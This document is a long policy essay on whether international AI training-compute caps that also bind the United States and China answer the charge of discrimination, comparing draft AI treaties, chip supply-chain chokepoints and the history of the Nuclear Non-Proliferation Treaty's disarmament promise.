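# Whether AI compute caps that also bind the chip-supplier states answer the charge of discrimination

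## The objection and the proposed answer

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power used in any one training run of an AI system. No international cap is in force today, but researchers have drafted treaties that would create one, mainly because they fear AI systems that humans cannot control. The drafts depend on the fact that training a leading AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, and that firms in a handful of countries control steps in making those chips that nobody else can readily take over. Those countries, the supplier states, could enforce a cap on the rest of the world by refusing to sell.

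The supplier states' control over chips also gives other states grounds for complaint. If the United States can keep Brazil under a limit by withholding chips, Brazil will ask what limit the United States is under. Governments have asked a similar question about nuclear weapons for more than fifty years, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five states keep weapons that all its other members give up. The *discrimination objection* is the complaint that a regime gives a few states rights, exemptions or powers and denies them to the rest. One proposed reply is a *symmetric cap*, under which the supplier states and China, which like the United States hosts leading AI developers, accept the same compute limit and the same inspection as everyone else.

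### Training compute, and why chips make it countable

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model does better at its task. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are above the draft's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

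Pre-training is the first large training run, on a vast body of data. Developers usually follow it with post-training, further runs that adapt the model to particular tasks or improve its behaviour. Inference is running the model to answer a question. It does not adjust the model's parameters, and a training cap does not restrict it.

The amount of arithmetic in a training run is the number of chips times the speed of each times how long they run. Nvidia's H100, which the drafters use as a unit of computing capacity (the "H100-equivalent"), has a rated speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At half that speed, the utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, one H100 would need about 256 years to do the arithmetic behind DeepSeek-R1, and a thousand would need about three months. So an inspector who knows how many chips a developer has and how long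 they ran can put an upper bound on the size of any training run without reading its code.

Chips are also much easier to find than software. They are expensive (sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025), and an inspector can tell them from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, according to the notes to a related draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It. Researchers proposing a separate pause concede, in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, that a small model on a single computer may escape detection. But they argue that a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond OpenAI's Astra, and would have to disguise the work of all those chips as something else, such as commercial inference. The researchers want the pause, which is a reason to discount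 their argument somewhat, but the multiplication above supports the same conclusion.

However, a chip count alone cannot separate training from inference, so somebody also has to check what the chips are doing. FLOP are also only a proxy for what people worry about, which is what a model can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. A cap that stays at the same figure therefore gets looser every year, so it is important who may change the figure.

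### Who holds which chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that very few firms can perform, so whoever controls those firms can cut everyone else off. The AI chip supply chain has several chokepoints, in different countries.

It begins in the United States. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, by the account in the If Anyone Builds It notes, and chip designers depend on software from American firms, which Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, credits with 96% of that market on data from around 2021. The finished design then usually goes to Taiwan, where TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. TSMC's plants print the finest circuit patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and exactly one company in the world builds those: ASML, of the Netherlands, which TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* still lists as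 the only supplier. (ASML in turn depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for its mirrors.)

A wafer needs a coating of light-sensitive material, called photoresist, before light can print a pattern on it. DIGITIMES reports that a handful of Japanese companies had roughly 76% of the photoresist market in 2023. By Lin's figures, two Japanese toolmakers, Screen and Tokyo Electron, had 96% of the market for the machines that apply photoresist. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory beside its processor. Two or three companies dominate that market, led by South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung.

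China's leverage is at the other end of the supply chain, in raw materials such as refined rare earths and the gallium and germanium used in semiconductors. In December 2024 it restricted exports of several such materials to the United States, which many observers read as retaliation for American chip controls. In April 2025 it put controls on seven rare earths, and it widened them that October. The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony is suspended until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), and the wider rare-earth controls are suspended until 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. General licensing requirements for the minerals remain, so China has only paused its use of this leverage.

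A country can dominate a market without controlling a chokepoint. Japan sells 88% of the world's wafer handlers, but Lin points out that they are fairly simple and that five other countries also make them. Countries can sometimes get around real chokepoints too. China's SMIC reportedly made seven-nanometre chips with an older generation of lithography machine.

No single country controls the whole AI chip supply chain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that American export controls on AI chips rely on the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Some countries that control a chokepoint don't host a leading AI developer. The Netherlands has a monopoly on EUV machines but no developer near the frontier, so a training cap would cost it little beyond any sales ASML lost. The United States controls chokepoints and hosts leading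 developers. China hosts leading developers and controls minerals, but it is the main target of other countries' chip controls. The hard part of binding the suppliers is therefore binding the United States and China, although China is a supplier only in a limited sense.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT came into force in 1970, and 191 states have joined it. North Korea later announced that it was leaving, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a nuclear device before 1967. These five keep their weapons. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons and accepts *safeguards*, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In exchange, the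 treaty promises all members access to peaceful nuclear technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which discusses the treaty as a model for AI, describes this access as conditional on compliance with the safeguards. All members, including the five, also undertake to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament. Many of the states without nuclear weapons consider that promise broken.

### Six inequalities

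People already make this complaint about AI. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that representatives from the Global South worried that export controls, licensing requirements and lack of access to compute would hold back their countries' development. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz notes that schemes built on a "club" of technologically advanced states risk deepening the divide between haves and have-nots, a standing criticism of the nuclear regime.

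But "discriminatory" covers several different grievances, and an answer to one need not answer another. At least six are worth keeping apart.

1. *What is permitted.* Some states may do what others may not, as only five may have nuclear weapons under the NPT. A compute cap would be unequal in this way if American developers could train at 10²⁶ FLOP while Indian ones had to stop at 10²⁴.
2. *Starting position.* A rule can be the same for everyone and still arrive after some states have taken what it forbids. On the day a cap took effect, American and Chinese firms would still own the models that they had trained above it, and a Nigerian firm would probably own none.
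3. *Inspection.* The NPT obliges the states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards and puts no such duty on the other five. Under a similar AI treaty, inspectors might have the run of every large data centre in Brazil but see only the American sites that Washington chose to list.
4. *Exemptions.* A carve-out in neutral wording helps whoever has something to put in it. An exemption for military computing would be worth a great deal to the Pentagon and nothing to a state whose army owns no cluster.
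5. *Enforcement.* The five nuclear-weapon states are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and each can veto sanctions against itself. If Indonesia broke a compute cap, the suppliers could stop its chips, whereas Indonesia could stop nothing if the United States broke it.
6. *Who decides.* Somebody has to interpret the rules and revise them. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the governing council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto a change to the cap.

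An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 already has several of these features, although it limits who may get chips, not the size of training runs. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need a licence, unless they are for a qualifying recipient that is headquartered in the United States or has a parent company headquartered there. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers also need a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company from China or another restricted country. An H100 is rated at 15,824 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The US government wrote the rule,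 grants the licences and can add countries to the list. Its stated reason for adding the five countries is the risk of diversion, which is a real security concern, but a data-centre owner in Kuala Lumpur could still object that the exemption is only for American companies and their subsidiaries.

The charge of discrimination may not matter much, since nearly every state joined the NPT even though it is openly unequal. A state with a grievance against a compute cap might sign too, because under the draft by Scher and colleagues any country that stays outside loses access to AI chips. But the history Hatz reviews includes a refusal. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and co-authors, one of the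 works in the review, conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. In their account, the NPT became possible only later, once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop further spread. If that is right, how much the objection matters depends on who raises it. China can block a cap it finds discriminatory, and although Brazil probably can't, it can make the cap harder to run by cooperating grudgingly or sheltering those who evade it.

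### The symmetric cap

The proposed answer is to apply the same duty to every party. In the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, "each Party" bans training runs above the threshold within its jurisdiction, and the United States and China are both parties. This is attractive after the Baruch Plan because the cap most restricts whichever country is ahead, which makes it harder to accuse that country of using the treaty to race ahead. Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their agreement that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

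On its face, though, a symmetric cap removes only the inequality in what states are permitted to do, which it does as soon as the treaty takes effect. It does nothing about the models and chips that some states already have. It also leaves open whether military computing counts, who would cut off chips to a state that controls their supply, and who may raise or lower the cap later. Inspection is an arguable exception, since a symmetric cap by definition comes with the same inspection for all. But inspection would be equal in practice only if inspectors could enter American and Chinese clusters as freely as anyone else's, and a shared cap can't ensure that.

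No government has accepted such a cap, symmetric or otherwise. The United States and China have agreed to talk, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the first meeting would take place by November. That month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but the agreement appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It also puts no limit on training. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Even Dario Amodei of Anthropic,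 who called in September for the industry to slow its pace, concedes that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026). For now the terms of a symmetric cap exist only in drafts, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will to adopt theirs does not yet exist.

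## What the proposals would oblige the United States and China to do

Scher and colleagues published the fullest draft of a symmetric cap in November 2025 and have since revised it. Unlike the NPT, the draft has a single class of members, and most of its duties begin with the words "Each Party". Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and leave many details to annexes that don't exist yet. Still, the fifteen articles are specific enough for a reader to work out what an American or Chinese government would have to do.

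Under Article I, each Party agrees not to develop artificial superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from developing it. The draft's working definition of superintelligence is AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the later articles restrict things that inspectors can count. Under Article II, any AI development that breaks these limits without authorisation is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, so a government could not excuse an oversized training run by saying it had a harmless purpose.

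### Limits on training

Article IV bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Each Party promises not to carry out such a run or let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. This wording appears to cover armies as well as companies. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are legal but need prior approval. Anyone may carry out a run below 10²² FLOP without reporting it.

The ceiling for post-training is ten times lower, at 10²³ FLOP, because of the models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The developers of many of them have published the parameters, so no treaty could recall every copy. The draft lets people keep using these models but limits how far anyone may improve them, by counting all further training of a model older than the agreement as post-training. A developer might try to get around the ceiling with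 several runs in a row, each just under it. The definitions don't rule this out, but each run would need approval, so an inspector could refuse the second.

To get a training run approved, a developer would have to open all its training code and data to the overseers and use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China, present at the site, would then have to agree in writing. Either country's inspectors could therefore stop a run in the other country or in a third, such as Brazil, which would have no say over runs abroad. So even the article that sets an equal ceiling gives the United States and China a power that other states lack.

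A cap doesn't need this arrangement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is a version of the same treaty with the same thresholds, but it leaves approval to an international agency. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, unless the agency has asked for more time.

Both versions allow exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and an exception can cover a run above 10²⁴ FLOP. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body decides which activities are safe, but either the United States or China can veto the decision. In the other version, two-thirds of a fifteen-member council must vote for an exception.

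### Declaring the chips

A ban on large training runs is hard to enforce if people can assemble large clusters in private. Article V therefore requires each Party to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in its territory and, within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, to place it in a facility declared to the technical body. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a task. Two H100 servers with eight chips each are within the limit, but adding a third in the same building would put all three over it.

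The choice of 16 has a lot to do with the training thresholds. At full rated speed, sixteen H100s together do about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second:

- They reach 10²² FLOP after about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
- They reach 10²⁴ FLOP after 100 times as long, or about two years.

Scher and colleagues get the same times by assuming that H100s use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles their speed, but reach only half their rated speed. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't let a developer perform more operations under the cap, because the draft still counts every operation. So somebody with a small undeclared cluster could easily complete a run that needed approval, but would have to keep it busy for two years to break the main ban.

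The rule looks weaker against illegal post-training. Sixteen H100s, which nobody has to declare, can perform 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so somebody who had downloaded a powerful model could break the post-training ban in that time. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to come down to eight H100s, but that would only increase the time to about five months.

The countries with the most chips would have the most to report. Each Party would give the technical body a register of the location, type and quantity of the chips in its covered clusters, with serial numbers where it has them, and update it every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, even within its own borders, and nobody could destroy broken chips unsupervised. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, as long as they accept monitoring. Owners of small clusters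 might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could rely on eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

### Limits on chip production and research

Article VI restricts what the supplier states may make and sell. Chip plants may make AI chips only where monitors can track them from the factory to the data centre, and the United States and China may jointly limit how many are made worldwide each year. Sales of AI chips between Parties would normally be allowed, but sales of chip-making equipment would normally be refused, because a country might join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave. Each equipment sale would need the consent of both the United States and China, so China could block the shipment of a Dutch lithography machine to an American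 plant.

Taiwan would have to take part, but its disputed status complicates membership. It is not a party to the NPT, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

Parties would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside the agreement. Sales of other advanced chips to those countries would need authorisation. The draft defines "advanced" as anything made on a 28-nanometre process or better, which includes the processors in phones and laptops. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member states, under monitoring, but Scher and colleagues mention that the Parties could ban that too.

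Article VIII restricts research, which Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea. They include it because a cap on FLOP doesn't stop researchers from getting more out of each FLOP. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention could undermine the cap with little warning.

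The restrictions would cover research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and the design of faster or more efficient chips. Officials would ban some of this research and allow the rest under monitoring. Work on Nvidia's next generation of chips would be either banned or monitored, so the United States would be restricting one of its most valuable industries as well as its AI developers. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

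Each Party would also have to pass laws punishing illegal research, and American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have on the order of 5,000 researchers.

A state may leave the agreement after giving a year's notice. During that year it must hand over or permanently disable its covered clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. The United States would have to do this too, though it is hard to picture an American government complying.

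### How far the leaders would have to step back

Leading developers already train models with far more compute than the cap allows. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the cap. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which is 20 times the cap. Only a model as old as GPT-2, which took 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, would have needed no approval.

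The gap must be much wider for the largest runs of 2026, but public data on them are scarce. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of frontier models grows by a factor of four to five a year. If that rate has held since GPT-4's release, the largest runs now take between 2.6 × 10²⁷ and 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a few thousand times the cap. This extrapolates from one old model and could easily be several times too high or too low, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at half speed, would reach the cap for a training run in under six hours.

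The cap would reduce the ability of new models less than it reduced their training compute, because training methods have improved. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by a factor of 20 in about 2.7 years. On that trend, a developer at the end of 2025 could have matched the original GPT-4 within the cap. The leaders' new models would therefore start from roughly that level, or somewhat above it by now, while their existing models stayed in use.

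### Other proposals

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a shorter treaty with the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. It is much harsher on the leaders in one respect, because states would have to ban owning and using systems above the ceiling as well as building them, for both civilian and military purposes. Read literally, the ban would have required OpenAI to switch off GPT-4.

However, the treaty is much vaguer about enforcing the ban. States would report their own large concentrations of chips. They would only promise to negotiate in good faith on inspections, an international agency and ending an AI arms race, as NPT members do on disarmament. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, so it could be in force without either the United States or China. It has no clause that cuts off chips to states that don't join.

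*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines export controls, tamper-proof FLOP limits built into the chips, and licences that chips need to keep working. The built-in limits would bind an American buyer as firmly as a Brazilian one, though somebody would have to issue the licences. The paper doesn't commit to a number, but mentions that regulatory proposals often use 10²⁵ FLOP.

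Some proposals, such as Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, mainly restrict outsiders. It follows the NPT's export rule, which bars members from supplying nuclear material to countries without safeguards. Members of the agreement would refuse to sell large quantities of the latest AI chips to any country until an international agency had found that that country's regulation of frontier AI met agreed standards.

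Members would also have to regulate their own developers and keep track of their chips, but they would not face a fixed limit on training compute. Training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP would at first require a risk assessment and perhaps later advance approval. Regulators would raise this threshold over time so that it covered only the few largest systems. An American company could therefore keep training bigger models as long as its regulator judged the risks acceptable.

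Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China. He concedes that people may criticise the agreement as they criticise the NPT, for unfairly dividing states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that aren't, and he names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers who might resent it. But he points out that fewer than one in 400,000 chips are the latest AI chips, and that American export controls already shut China out, so certification would at least offer it a way in. He may be right that this would be an improvement for China, but it doesn't answer the discrimination objection, because the countries setting the standards would be the ones that already control the chips.

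*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) also addresses the United States and its democratic allies, and proposes that they regulate the AI supply chain. The title comes from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which the United States used its early lead in nuclear technology to make commitments about the technology's peaceful use. As with the Secure Chips Agreement, the suppliers would lead, and China would not be among them.

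| Proposal | Whom it binds | Limit on their own training | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement by Scher and colleagues | Every party, including the United States and China | 10²⁴ FLOP for new models, 10²³ for post-training | AI chips and the equipment to make them; other advanced chips unless authorised |
| Treaty by Miotti and Wasil | Every party, once any two states have ratified | 10²⁴ FLOP, with a ban on owning or using anything larger | Nothing specified |
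| Compute Pause Button of Al Ramiah and colleagues | All developers, partly through limits built into chips | No figure chosen | Chips, through export controls |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Participating states, probably without China | No fixed ceiling; extra scrutiny above about 10²⁶ FLOP | Large quantities of the latest AI chips |

### Why the drafters bind the leaders

Scher and colleagues would bind the United States and China because they think a superintelligent system would endanger everyone, wherever it was built. A cap on Brazil and India alone would leave out the two countries where such a system is most likely to be built. Stopping only one of the two wouldn't help for long either, since they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next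 competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

This argument is about safety, so it would be just as strong if no country had ever complained about discrimination. It supports equal treatment only where unequal treatment would be dangerous. It justifies holding American and Brazilian developers to the same ceiling but not giving Brazil a say over American training runs, and the draft doesn't give it one. When Scher and colleagues discuss fairness, they treat it as a practical matter, worrying that gentler inspection of sensitive sites could make the agreement less viable if other states thought it unfair.

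The argument also depends on a premise that many people reject. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task, but most gave a lower figure. A government that agreed with the majority might still think the risk justified a treaty, but it would have less reason to give up a technological lead.

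Scher and colleagues write that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was concerned enough to agree to a halt. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't assume that the political will exists.

For this reason Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route, as one possibility and not a recommendation. The leaders of the two countries would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against targets such as power grids and hospitals. The two countries would then make yearly confidential disclosures about their most consequential AI systems and give advance notice of major training runs. They would negotiate the cap only in the third stage, while testing the inspection methods on each other, and it would take effect in the fourth. The United States and China would therefore take on duties to each other before asking the rest of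 the world to accept a cap, whereas under the NPT the states without nuclear weapons had to give something up first.

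## The disarmament promise in the NPT and what became of it

In return, the states without nuclear weapons got Article VI of the NPT, which is one sentence long. "Each of the Parties" undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" for ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and for nuclear disarmament. They also undertake to negotiate a treaty on general and complete disarmament, covering weapons of every kind, "under strict and effective international control".

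So the duty is to negotiate. The sentence sets no number of warheads and no penalty. It mentions timing only for the arms race, and inspection only for the general disarmament treaty, which has never been concluded. The preamble weakens the duty further by placing the elimination of nuclear weapons under that same treaty. A nuclear-weapon state can therefore argue that it need not give up its warheads until all countries give up their conventional weapons too.

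The negotiators set deadlines when they wanted them. Article III of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), gave the first members without nuclear weapons 180 days from the treaty's entry into force to start negotiating their inspection agreements, and then 18 months to bring them into force.

### Why the text is so loose

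In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical treaty drafts to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC) in Geneva. Neither contained anything like Article VI. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries 2015) uses the negotiating records to explain how the article got into the treaty and why it stayed vague.

India, Sweden and others wanted a package deal in which they would renounce nuclear weapons if the states that had them agreed to specific steps, such as a ban on all nuclear tests, an end to producing uranium and plutonium for bombs, and cuts in the American and Soviet arsenals. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain answered that insisting on these steps would make a treaty impossible. Jorge Castañeda, the Mexican ambassador who introduced the wording that became Article VI, accepted this and called the result an "imperfect obligation". Sweden's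 Alva Myrdal eventually conceded too, partly on the legal ground that states could hardly bind themselves to reach an agreement, since that also requires the other side's consent. India rejected the treaty.

Harries argues that the other countries signed because the spread of nuclear weapons threatened them more than the injustice did. They still resented the injustice. Franz Josef Strauss, a West German minister, called the treaty "a new Versailles", and Italy's ambassador compared a permanent treaty to an iron corset.

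The dissatisfied states did win two ways to keep up the pressure. The treaty would run for 25 years before its members decided whether to extend it, and they could meet every five years to review how it was working. Myrdal told the ENDC that she had heard no objection to her proposal for these reviews. British officials planned to tell the West Germans that a review would let states without nuclear weapons "hold a pistol to the heads" of those that had them.

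But the reviews had no means of enforcing disarmament. Myrdal asked what would happen if a review found progress unsatisfactory, and nobody had an answer. Sweden tried and failed to make a lack of disarmament an explicit ground for leaving the treaty. The other members cannot add a deadline on their own, because an amendment needs the vote of every nuclear-weapon state.

### From the first reviews to the ban treaty

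Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* reports that at one of the early review conferences, most participants held that the nuclear-weapon states were not doing what Article VI required. They had good reason, since by the usual public estimates the world's stockpile of nuclear warheads grew from a little under 40,000 when the treaty took effect in 1970 to a peak of about 70,000 in 1986.

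The treaty's initial 25-year term ended in 1995. Members could have kept some leverage over the five nuclear-weapon states by extending it for one or more fixed periods, but they made it permanent. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, counted 116 statements in the debate, with 78 states in favour of indefinite extension. Several, including Ireland and Sweden, recommended it as the best way to promote disarmament. Harries thinks the extension was clearly good for security, because states could now rely on their neighbours' restraint indefinitely. However, it also made an uneasy compromise permanent.

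A year later, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) gave the strongest reading of Article VI. The UN General Assembly had asked the court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split evenly on the central part of that question, but they agreed unanimously that states must pursue "and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament.

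Lawyers distinguish a duty of conduct, such as a doctor's duty to treat a patient with care, from a duty of result, such as a courier's duty to deliver a parcel. In the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the court interpreted Article VI as a duty "to achieve a precise result", which is close to what Myrdal had thought hardly feasible in law. But the opinion was only advisory, and the court didn't supply the deadline that Article VI lacks, so a state can owe the result for decades without anyone being able to say when it defaulted.

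In 2000 the members came closest to filling in the blanks. They agreed by consensus on thirteen practical steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the five to eliminate their arsenals. The steps called for:

- an early start for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which states had adopted in 1996
- a treaty banning the production of material for nuclear weapons, if possible within five years
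- deeper American and Russian cuts under two treaties, START II and START III
- the preservation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences

The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002, and neither START II nor START III took effect. When Harries wrote in 2015, the test ban was still not in force and negotiations on the production ban had not begun. The thirteen steps set out a programme and one target date, but they were political commitments with no penalty for missing them.

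In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, filed cases against nine states at the ICJ, according to Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*. It asked the court to declare that they had broken their disarmament obligations and to order them to comply within a year. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan reached a judgment, and in October 2016 the court dismissed all three without considering whether the three states had broken their obligations.

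The International Court of Justice dismissed the Marshall Islands' case against Britain on the ground that no legal dispute had existed when it was filed. The case depended partly on a 2014 speech in Mexico, in which the Marshall Islands' representative had accused the nuclear-armed states of failing in their legal obligations. In *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the court noted that Britain hadn't attended the conference and that the speech didn't specify what Britain had done wrong. The judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided the case. The ruling doesn't clear Britain of breaking Article VI, but it illustrates how hard it is to litigate a general promise.

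Many states then gave up on persuading the five to disarm, and 122 of them voted in 2017 to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. No state with nuclear weapons has joined it, so it binds mostly states that had already renounced them.

### The end of New START

While the NPT's members argued about Article VI, the United States and Russia had binding limits. New START, which they signed in 2010, allowed each to deploy at most 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 missiles and bombers to carry them, with on-site inspections, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

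For the first time since 1972, there are no agreed limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals. Russia offered to keep to New START's warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. The United States wasn't interested, because it didn't want to restrict itself while China was building up, according to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast published two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But Kommersant writes that the two countries have no informal understanding either, and six months would have run out in August anyway.

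*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November, agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won. Even if that account is accurate, such a statement doesn't limit any country's arsenal.

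### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members met in New York in April and May 2026 for their eleventh review and failed, for the third time in a row, to agree on a final document. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had circulated a first draft early to leave time for negotiation. It shrank from thirteen pages to eight, and the section on disarmament changed most. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) has a list of what negotiators removed or weakened, including:

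- the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension doesn't imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons
- criticism of states that modernise or expand their arsenals
- references to no first use and to a successor to New START
- moratoriums on producing material for nuclear weapons
- stronger wording on legally binding promises not to attack states without nuclear weapons

The deletion of the language on indefinite extension matters because the main worry about the 1995 decision was that making the treaty permanent would also make the arsenals permanent.

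The final draft recommended "constructive dialogue", which "could facilitate future arms control discussions", instead of calling on the five to negotiate disarmament urgently. Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) points out that this is weaker than Article VI itself, which already requires the five to negotiate.

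The UN's list doesn't identify who wanted each deletion. But Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five worked together, despite their quarrels, to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons. Both work for the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives much the same account, and adds that the five removed even mild requests for transparency.

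One of those requests concerned reporting. Earlier drafts would have had the five present national reports on their record at interactive sessions in every review cycle. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy 2026), the final draft would have had them do so only in the next cycle, at a "private plenary". But when the United States tried to delete support for the test-ban treaty, a large majority of the other members kept it in.

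The immediate dispute was about Iran. The United States insisted on a paragraph stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. Viet concluded that he had no consensus and never put the document to a decision. The United States said afterwards that it had been ready to accept the text.

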